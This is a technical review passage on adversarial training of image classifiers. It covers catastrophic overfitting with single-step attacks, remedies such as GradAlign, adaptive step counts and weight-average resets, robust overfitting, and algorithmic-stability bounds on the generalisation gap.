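Two of the single-step runs in the table ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then loses that robustness within an epoch or two.

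Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so one step had solved the inner maximisation almost as well as many steps until training changed the network.

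When single-step training suddenly loses robustness, accuracy against the training attack suddenly improves. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopping if accuracy against it suddenly drops. Stopping early saves some robustness but leaves the network with less training, and in their table clean accuracy fell by 14 points.

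The failure is not peculiar to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it with another one-step attack as well.

### How a bent loss surface defeats one step

FGSM takes a single step of the full budget size, so it can miss the maximum loss if the input gradient changes within the budget. Training then lowers the loss at the end of that step, but the training loss does not depend on the points along the way.

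Let t be the distance moved along the line from the clean image to the FGSM perturbation, as a share of the full distance. Suppose that early in training the loss on this line is 0.2 + 2t. FGSM jumps to t = 1 and finds the maximum, 2.2. Now suppose that training bends the loss into

0.2 + 13.5t(1 − t)²

This curve also has a maximum of 2.2, but at t = 1/3. At t = 1 the loss is 0.2, the same as for the clean image. The training loss has fallen by 2, but the worst case has not improved. The results below assume that attacks with smaller signed steps stay on the same line.

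| Attack | Positions visited | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 | 0, 1 | 0.20 |
| Two steps of 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.20 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.89 |

The first step of the two-step attack overshoots the peak. The slope is reversed there, so the second step returns to the clean image. The four-step attack cycles around the peak without reaching it, but ends at a harmful input.

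Collapsed networks do have loss surfaces of this kind. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) caused a collapse by using steps of 14/255, and found that the loss then peaked in the middle of the budget. Images with large input gradients were the most likely to show this first. Wong and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network more often fell short of the edge of the budget. Once the loss surface has this shape, FGSM produces nearly harmless inputs, so training on them no longer makes the network more robust.

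Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how much the loss bends with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point inside the budget. It is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In their run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which robustness collapsed.

A network with random initial weights is well aligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for a very wide one-layer network, and they measured 0.85 for an untrained residual network. FGSM is therefore a good attack at the start, but training weakens it.

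They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. A slight random change to the image switched on nearly half of that filter's ReLU units and so changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

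### What a random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by varying the size of the pixel changes. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD examples in which they had moved every pixel to the nearest limit of its allowed range. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety is not essential.

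Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. With a step size α, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With a random start, ε = 8 and α = 10, the mean squared change is 50.5, so the typical change is 7.1 units instead of 8. A linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance. With α = 16 the typical change is 8 again, as in plain FGSM, and that run collapsed. If the length of the change is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7 units should work as well as random starts. With early stopping in every case, the 7-unit step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for full-length FGSM.

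*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reported no collapse with steps of 4/255. But short steps leave the outer part of the budget unattacked, and random starts only postpone collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

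*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery instead. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered from several collapses and ended up robust, while ordinary training with random starts failed after around 15,000 batches. This suggests that training can succeed with only occasional use of a multi-step attack.

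### Local linearity and the number of steps

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how the surface changes with the number of attack steps. Their local linearity measure is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and searched for this maximum with 50 gradient steps.

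| Attack steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 is very large, given that a network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. From 2 to 4 steps, the error shrank about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rose by 46 points. Going from 4 to 16 steps added another 0.23 points.

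The same measure, γ, can also be used to prevent this loss of robustness. By definition, no allowed perturbation δ changes the loss by more than |δ·∇L(x)| + γ. Qin and colleagues train on clean images and add both terms to the loss, using a short attack to find the point where the linear approximation is worst. Penalizing γ alone, with two attack steps, gave 44.50% robust accuracy, compared with zero for ordinary two-step adversarial training.

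On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the full method used two steps and kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. It took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 it needed ten steps, was no more robust than adversarial training, and lost 13 points of clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, keeps the single attack step and adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But lowering the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff: adding noise takes no extra computation but fails at larger budgets, while enforcing local linearity works there but takes more computation.

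### Adding steps when the attack bends

Another option is to pay for extra steps only when the surface starts to bend. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, detect the bending from the length of the perturbation. They replace PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner of the budget at each step:

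δ ← (1 − s)δ + s·ε·sign(∇L(x + δ))

The share s starts at 1 and shrinks. The final perturbation is a weighted average of the corners the attack moved toward, so it stays within the budget. If the gradient keeps its signs, every corner is the same and each pixel ends at its limit. If a pixel's gradient changes sign, the contributions partly cancel.

The distortion is the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by its largest possible value, ε√d for d pixel values. After two steps with equal weights, a pixel whose sign flipped ends at zero, so the distortion is the square root of the share that did not flip. It is 0.95 if 10% flipped and 0.84 if 30% did. In the experiments, more than 30% of signs always flipped in collapsed networks, while as few as 10% flipped in robust ones. The distortion can warn of a collapse even when the attack usually fails, since the two-step attack that revealed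 the collapse fooled the network on only 16% of images.

Their training method checks the distortion at the start of every epoch.

1. Run the two-step attack on the first few batches and average the distortion.
2. If it is above a threshold, halve the number of attack steps used in the previous epoch, to no fewer than one.
3. If it is below the threshold, add two steps, up to a set maximum.
4. Use that number for the rest of the epoch.

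Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also prove that extra steps change little when the distortion is high. If the distortion is at least √(1 − η), the perturbation after K steps is within √((K − 1)η) · ε√d of the perturbation after one step, and the resulting parameter gradients differ by at most a smoothness constant times that distance. The bound is small only when the distortion is very close to 1. At a distortion of 0.9, η is 0.19, and the bound for ten steps is 1.3 times the length of the longest allowed perturbation, so it does not show that the extra steps are useless there.

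On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a threshold of 0.9, the adaptive method nearly matched the robustness of ten-step PGD in about a third of the time. It reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, while ten-step PGD reached 45.38% in 49.8 minutes. Two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes. The adaptive method's advantage over two-step PGD was larger at 16/255, where it kept 29.57% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 24.76% for the two-step network.

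### A collapse within 100 batches

These methods explain why one step fails on a bent surface, but not why training enters such a state so suddenly and cannot get out. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the network's weights. Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average. After each batch, this average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights.

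| Measure | Current weights before the collapse | Current weights 100 batches later | Averaged weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% | 44% to 46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

The average survived partly because it changes so slowly. Weights from the last 100 batches make up only about 5% of it.

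Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. On the paths measured after the collapse, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly in the last part of the path. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout and was no lower at the collapsed end.

From this, Pan argues that the weights drift sideways, in a direction where the loss has almost no slope. Random gradient noise can move them that way, and training does not correct the drift. Averaging over many updates cancels much of the noise. Pan states these arguments as informal propositions, not full proofs.

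The training loss may be less flat than it looks. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns part of the target probability to wrong classes. If it spreads 40% evenly over the ten classes, even a perfect model has a loss of 1.44, and a guessing model has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change at a loss of 1.8 would then be about a sixth of the range between those two values. A real fall in the training loss would also fit better with the run in which FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse.

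Finer measurements showed some warning of the collapse. The cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. A three-step attack did not detect the collapse, because the network's accuracy under it rose to 86% even as a ten-step attack defeated it.

The images also failed in a partly predictable order. About 16% of those that were robust at first failed at least 100 batches before the median, and these tended to have smaller margins beforehand. The order was similar in a separately trained network.

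### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy, called the guard, uses a robustness test on 1,000 held-out images that the training protocol already runs after each epoch.

1. Compare accuracy under ten-step PGD with the best value so far.
2. If it has dropped by more than 8 points, replace the current weights with their average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow at most five in a run.

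Healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6, so a threshold of 8 separates the two. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch in one run, and by then the average was already damaged. That run ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.61% when the threshold was 8.

The guard works only if the training method's average stays robust. Pan's single-step method trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked versions, both for each image and across the batch. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Results for the other methods come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast training methods under the same protocol and keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images.

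| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's method with the guard | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method matched or slightly beat averaged multi-step training in about half the time (1.05 hours compared with about 2). Multi-step training without averaging was 3 to 6 points worse, so the choice of baseline matters more than the differences between the leading methods.

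The guard was only partly responsible for these results. It never triggered a reset on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the results there come from the penalties alone. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the guard and none collapsed with it, but it triggered resets in only one of the four guarded runs. (Pan's text reports three resets in that run, but the results table lists four.) The other run that had collapsed without the guard did not collapse with it, even though there was no reset. Pan notes that small changes to the code alter which runs collapse.

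The evidence for the rescue therefore comes mostly from one run and its control experiments. In one control, a reset at a fixed epoch, without a detector, rescued the run almost as well, reaching 49.99% accuracy.

The guard does not help plain FGSM training. The average eventually follows the weights, and resets left the network at 38.34%, about what the benchmark reports without them. With no limit on resets, the guard made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this failure to a persistent bias in the drift. The 100-batch collapse was also measured on plain FGSM training, so random noise cannot fully explain it. Something in that training keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, plausibly the reward for bending the loss surface.

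Pan acknowledges that no collapses in four runs is still compatible with a true collapse rate of 53%, and that the penalties needed different strengths on each dataset. One unprotected network also collapsed without any warning on the held-out images. It scored 59.2% on those images under ten-step PGD, but only 25.6% on the test set under 50 steps.

### Hidden triggers and fixed step sizes

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with some class. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a collapsed network treats FGSM perturbations much like triggers. FGSM uses the true label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. The network can learn to use that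 information through a separate internal pathway instead of resisting the perturbation.

This would explain why accuracy on attacked training images can match or exceed accuracy on clean ones after a collapse, since the perturbation would give the model a useful clue to the class. To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages perturbations from resembling the average for their class. With a budget of 16/255, single-step training with random starts ended at 0.00% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the term and 33.99% with it. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with the term was only 14.76%.

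Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, a common treatment for backdoors, helped only briefly before the collapse returned. Zhao and colleagues also penalise weights far from their layer's average, and report that this keeps training stable. Pan's measurements suggest that the supposed pathway is hard to isolate. Restoring the fifth of the weight arrays that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

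In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse on the fixed size of the attack step. They tested a collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, on FGSM perturbations of many sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller size of 2/255. The network had adapted to perturbations of particular sizes, which they call epsilon overfitting.

PertAlign, their early-warning measure, is the cosine between the input gradients at the start and end of the attack. Training already does nearly all the computation for both gradients, so the check adds little computation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

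SORA, the training method, varies the step size and sets its upper limit from the curvature of the loss. Let v be the share of the initial slope that remains at the attacked input, averaged over recent batches. The limit is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a base step size. For example, if half the slope remains after a step of α₀, the limit is 2α₀, which is where a quadratic loss would peak. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and the limit. SORA is in effect a second-order attack that doesn't compute second derivatives.

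Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried, using the same settings. The method is consistent with both of the other 2026 accounts, because random step sizes make it harder for the network to lower its loss at a few predictable points and make the perturbations less uniform as clues. The results do not show whether bias or noise moves the weights.

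### How many steps keep training stable

*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) examined how large K must be to avoid collapse, and found that multi-step attacks avoid it at 8/255. The next table compares the results of Qin and colleagues, who tested with an attack that targets every wrong class, with those of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, who used random starts in their single-step runs and tested with AutoAttack.

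| Experiment | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 8 or 10 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.97% | 44.12% | 45.46% | 45.38% | – |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | – | 16.49% | 22.27% | 22.62% | – |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 3.92% | 7.14% | 10.88% | 11.30% | – |

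Two-step training is a borderline case at 8/255. It failed completely for Qin and colleagues, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust two-step network at the same budget, using steps of ε/2 and the fast schedule of Wong and colleagues. The two-step networks of Gowal and colleagues and of Wang and Zhang were also robust. The outcome seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training also collapses once the budget is large enough, and that GradAlign prevents this at 16/255. In the table, two-step training at 16/255 did not collapse, but it was clearly weaker than training with five steps. In these experiments, training with four or more steps did not collapse at budgets of up to 16/255.

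Step length offers a rough explanation. With a budget of 16 units, each of the two ε/2 steps is 8 units long, the same length as the single step that fails at a budget of 8. Plain FGSM training worked up to about 6 units, which would suggest at least three steps for a budget of 16. But step length cannot be the only factor, because Wang and Zhang used two steps of 8 units at a budget of 8 without a collapse.

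For these image classifiers, about four or five steps are enough for stability, which takes roughly five or six times the computation of ordinary training. The only reason to use more steps is to add robustness. Going from five to ten steps changed accuracy by less than half a point in every complete row of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's results. Gowal and colleagues saw larger gains beyond four steps, but partly because their longer attacks could travel farther in total.

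These numbers may depend on how long training runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs in most experiments, as did Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, who started from networks already trained on clean images. Single-step training with a random start can stay robust for 30 epochs and then lose its robustness at epoch 70, so two-step training that stays robust in a short run may still fail in a longer one.

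## Stronger attacks and overfitting to the training set

Training with four or more attack steps avoids sudden collapse in most experiments, but the network can still slowly lose robustness. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept training image classifiers well past their best point. Accuracy on attacked training images continued to rise while accuracy on attacked test images fell, which they called robust overfitting.

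On CIFAR-10, the decline began soon after the hundredth epoch, when the learning rate (the step size for weight updates) first dropped. The table shows the best robust accuracy and the average over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack, best | ℓ∞ attack, final | Euclidean attack, best | Euclidean attack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
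| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes overfitting to the training set as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

A weak training attack does not explain the decline. In their standard set-up, Rice and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps of 2 brightness units, enough to cross the whole budget, and their CIFAR-10 test attack also took ten steps. A stronger attack brings the training loss closer to the true worst case on the training images but gives no information about other images, so a network could have almost no loss anywhere in the budgets around all 50,000 training images and still fail on a new one.

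Stopping early was the most reliable remedy for overfitting. Rice and colleagues used robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop, and their 18-layer network kept 53.1% robust accuracy, close to its best of 53.3%. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images all ended with lower robust accuracy. Extra unlabelled images raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%, but it fluctuated so much that the final average was 52.9%. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted.

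Early stopping also raised plain PGD training slightly above the published TRADES result (57.7% compared with 56.6%). Comparisons between training attacks can therefore depend on when each run stopped.

### Whether more attack steps help

Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting in both single-step and ten-step training, so it does not depend on a particular number of steps. The clearest test of extra steps would vary only the number of attack steps, keep the perturbation budget fixed, and record both the best and the final accuracy.

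The closest evidence comes from runs by Robey and colleagues with BETA, their attack on the classification error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training with BETA eliminates robust overfitting. The final networks were within half a point of the best ones with 5, 10 or 20 attack steps, so changing the attack's objective mattered more than adding steps.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports a larger effect from a stronger attack. It treats training as a game in which lowering the learning rate gives the trainer an advantage, and it strengthens the attack at that point to restore the balance. Raising the attack budget from 8/255 to as much as 16/255 after the learning rate drop suppressed robust overfitting. When the budget was raised to 12/255, a network with averaged weights exceeded 57% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but raising it to 16/255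 reduced robustness.

The number of steps rose from 10 to about 20, in proportion to the budget, while the step size stayed at 2 units, so the extra steps mainly let the attack cover the larger budget. The experiment therefore supports using larger perturbations late in training, but it isn't evidence for closer convergence within the same budget.

### How stability bounds the gap

Algorithmic stability offers a way to bound the gap between training and test loss. Write φ(θ, z) for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of example z can cause. Let S be a training set of n examples, S′ the same set with one example replaced, and A(S) the model that training produces from S. Under the standard definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training is uniformly stable with constant γ if

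|φ(A(S), z) − φ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every S, every replacement and every test example z. A short argument turns this into a bound on the expected gap.

1. Draw training examples z₁ to zₙ and one more example z′ from the same source. Let S′ contain z′ in place of zᵢ.
2. Since zᵢ and z′ are interchangeable, the model trained on S has the same expected loss at zᵢ as the model trained on S′ has at z′.
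3. The expected loss of A(S) on a new example, minus its expected loss at zᵢ, is therefore the expected value of φ(A(S), z′) − φ(A(S′), z′).
4. That difference is at most γ for every i, so the expected test loss exceeds the expected training loss by at most γ.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that uniform stability is the most restrictive version of stability because it must hold for every possible dataset and test example. Weaker versions average over the data distribution.

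For ordinary training, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded γ in 2016. The idea is to compare two runs that process the same examples in the same order, apart from the replaced one. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, its gradient is never longer than G, and the learning rate η is small enough. An update on a shared example then cannot push the two runs apart. An update on the replaced example can separate them by up to 2Gη, and this example comes up about T/n times in T updates. The two models therefore end at most 2GηT/n apart on average, and their losses differ by at most

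2G²ηT/n.

With enough training examples, this bound is small even after many updates.

### A rougher loss surface

The argument fails for adversarial training because the worst-case loss is not smooth in the parameters. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* illustrates this with the loss log(1 + e^(θx)) at the input x = 1. If the attack can move x by up to ε, the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|)), which has a kink at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, the slope there jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

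In general, a tiny change in the parameters can move the worst perturbation from one side of the budget to the other, a distance of up to 2ε. If C is again the cross-smoothness constant, the parameter gradient can jump by as much as 2Cε. The paper proves that

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ P‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2Cε

where P is again the smoothness constant for a fixed input. The last term does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ come together. For random-batch training, the paper's guarantee therefore no longer makes the gradient vanish. It only limits how often the gradient exceeds a multiple of Cε.

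Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with this picture. In the last 2,000 updates of ordinary training the gradient was almost zero, but under attack it stayed larger, and it grew with the budget. The largest curvatures of the loss at the end of training also grew with the budget. (Feng and Paudice found that sharpness declined during adversarial training, but with full-dataset updates and a squared-error loss.)

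The researchers looked for jumps directly by moving a trained network's parameters slightly in opposite directions and comparing the perturbations PGD found. The two perturbations were very similar along a random direction but differed sharply along the direction of greatest curvature, where robust error also rose. The worst perturbation found by PGD can therefore change abruptly in real networks, as it does at the kink of a linear model.

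Gradually increasing the budget from zero at the start of training made the rough surface easier to handle. For an 18-layer network, it raised accuracy under 100-step APGD by about 1 to 1.5 points, depending on the attack's loss.

### An extra term that more data does not remove

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, analyzed how these jumps affect algorithmic stability. Suppose two runs of the one-parameter example with ε = 0.6 are at θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on the same input moves them to about −0.079 and −0.021. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.058, even though this update doesn't use the example that differs between their training sets.

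In general, every shared update can separate the runs by up to 2Cεη. For a loss that is convex in the parameters, Xiao and colleagues prove that

expected gap ≤ 2CGεηT + 2G²ηT/n.

Ordinary training has only the sampling term, 2G²ηT/n. The attack term, 2CGεηT, is proportional to the budget ε and does not fall as n grows. If C and G are equal, the budget is 8/255 and there are 50,000 training images, the attack term is about 1,570 times the sampling term.

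The attack term is present even when every attack is exact. It would disappear if the loss were strongly concave in the input. Farnia and Ozdaglar assumed this in earlier work and obtained only the sampling term.

Xiao and colleagues add their bound on the gap to a standard bound on how far training is from the lowest training loss. As T grows, that distance shrinks and the gap grows, so the total falls and then rises. If C = G = 1, the attack term makes the total reach its minimum about 40 times earlier than in ordinary training. They suggest this may explain robust overfitting and why early stopping works. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves their bound on the gap.

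### What the bound implies about weaker attacks

A corollary covers attacks that miss the maximum. If the perturbation that the attack returns is never further than Δ from the best one, the attack term becomes

2CG(ε + Δ)ηT.

Weaker attacks have a larger Δ and so a worse bound. Xiao and colleagues say that training with weak attacks also generalises worse in practice. But both perturbations lie within the budget, so Δ is at most 2ε, and even the weakest attack can only triple the attack term. They acknowledge that the bounds for weak and strong attacks have the same order, and suggest that their smoothness assumption or the stability framework may be too weak to separate the two.

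With a budget of 8 units, an attack that ends within 1 unit of the best perturbation has an attack term proportional to 9. An exact attack would reduce the term by only 11%, to 8. The distance Δ from the best perturbation is also an awkward measure of convergence for image classifiers, because PGD can reach almost the maximum loss at a peak far from that perturbation.

The corollary gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that weaker attacks generalise worse. For example, an attack that leaves every image unchanged reduces adversarial training to ordinary training, and the two runs move apart only when the replaced example comes up. The expected gap between training and test worst-case loss is then at most the sampling term, far below the limit for an exact attack. The network is not robust, but it is about equally vulnerable on training and test images. A small gap is useful only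 if the worst-case training loss is also low.

### Later analyses

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over the data instead of taking the worst dataset. For convex losses and a single pass through the training set, they replace the sampling term with one that depends on the noise in the gradients and on how good the starting parameters are. For non-convex losses, the term also depends on the curvature at the starting point. The attack term in their convex bound is the same as before, so using information about the data improves only the part that already shrinks with n. They assume an exact attack, so their bounds have no term for attack error.

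Wang, Liu and Gao's experiments with poisoned data show again that a small gap need not mean a robust network. They altered CIFAR-100 images imperceptibly to interfere with adversarial training. Stronger alterations reduced both the gap and the robust test accuracy.

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, do include the attack's remaining error. They study wide two-layer networks with smooth activations and the logistic loss, and make no assumption about how the data are distributed. If every training attack comes within β of the highest loss, the distance between two runs is at most of the order

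η√T + ηT/n + √(βηT).

The last term disappears when the attack is exact, but η√T remains because the worst-case loss still has kinks. The two terms are equal when the attack's shortfall β equals the learning rate η, so further attack steps help little once β is well below η.

They also prove that if m, a suitable multiple of this distance, is below 1, then the expected test loss is at most the expected training loss divided by 1 − m. In the table, all the unstated constants are 1, η = 0.001, T = 10,000 and n = 50,000.

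| Attack's shortfall β | Part due to the shortfall | Bound on the distance | Limit on test loss, relative to training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.316 | 0.416 | 1.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 1.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.132 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.11 |

Zhang, Wang and Arora conclude that more computation on the attack can improve generalisation. They cannot guarantee that the worst-case training loss falls steadily, even with an exact attack, so their results cover the best network among several updates rather than the last one. They also cite Cheng, Fu and Farnia, who found that a variant of adversarial training is more stable when its attack takes a single gradient step. The results are compatible because a simple attack can change more smoothly with the parameters than the true worst case does.

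Another approach is to smooth the trainer's objective. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* by keeping a second set of parameters u as an anchor and alternating between two operations.

1. Take adversarial training updates on the worst-case loss plus a penalty (p/2)‖θ − u‖², which holds θ near the anchor.
2. Move u part of the way towards θ.

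With a large enough p, the problem in the first operation is strongly convex in θ, so its exact solution changes little when one training example changes, and the anchor in turn minimises a smooth function. If the first operation comes close enough to its exact solution, the resulting bound on the gap has only a sampling term. Closeness here is the distance between θ and that solution, and the bound does not separately measure how far each attack is from its maximum.

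Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, against results from Gowal and colleagues.

| Training loss and data | Robust accuracy, ordinary updates | Robust accuracy, anchored updates |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Usual loss, extra unlabelled data | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| TRADES, extra unlabelled data | 59.45% | 62.76% |

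The method also stopped robust accuracy from declining late in training. But they acknowledge that ordinary weight averaging, which corresponds to their method with the penalty p reduced to zero, performs about as well. Weight averaging has no proof of uniform stability, so the experiments do not show that uniform stability is what prevents overfitting.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) finds that the dependence on the budget does carry over to training with several connected agents, along with growth as the sum of the learning rates increases.

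### How the bounds compare with the observed decline

The bounds are consistent with robust overfitting, but they do not explain its timing. The attack term in the bound grows with the sum of the learning rates. Xiao and colleagues used a common schedule, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. About 95% of the sum accumulates in the first 100 epochs, while robust test accuracy is still improving. Accuracy starts to fall just as the bound almost stops growing.

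The theory agrees better with their experiments at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Robust test accuracy again fell late in training, and it fell faster with larger budgets, over a range from 2/255 to 10/255. The rate of decline lay between √T and T. This matches the range in their theory, since they also prove that for some approximately smooth functions the two runs separate at least in proportion to ε√T. The theory therefore cannot rule out the instability for approximately smooth functions in general, though the proof does not show that a neural network's worst-case loss is one of the functions for which this lower bound holds.

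The size of the bound is another problem. With C = G = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the attack term reaches 2.3, the loss of a model guessing uniformly among ten classes, after about 3,700 updates. With batches of 128 images, that is fewer than ten passes through CIFAR-10. After that, the bound is consistent with almost any test performance. The convex version also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true for neural networks.

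Results at budgets above 8/255 are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from its best value to its final value by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. An upper bound that grows with ε is compatible with this shrinking drop but does not predict it.

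### Features shared between classes

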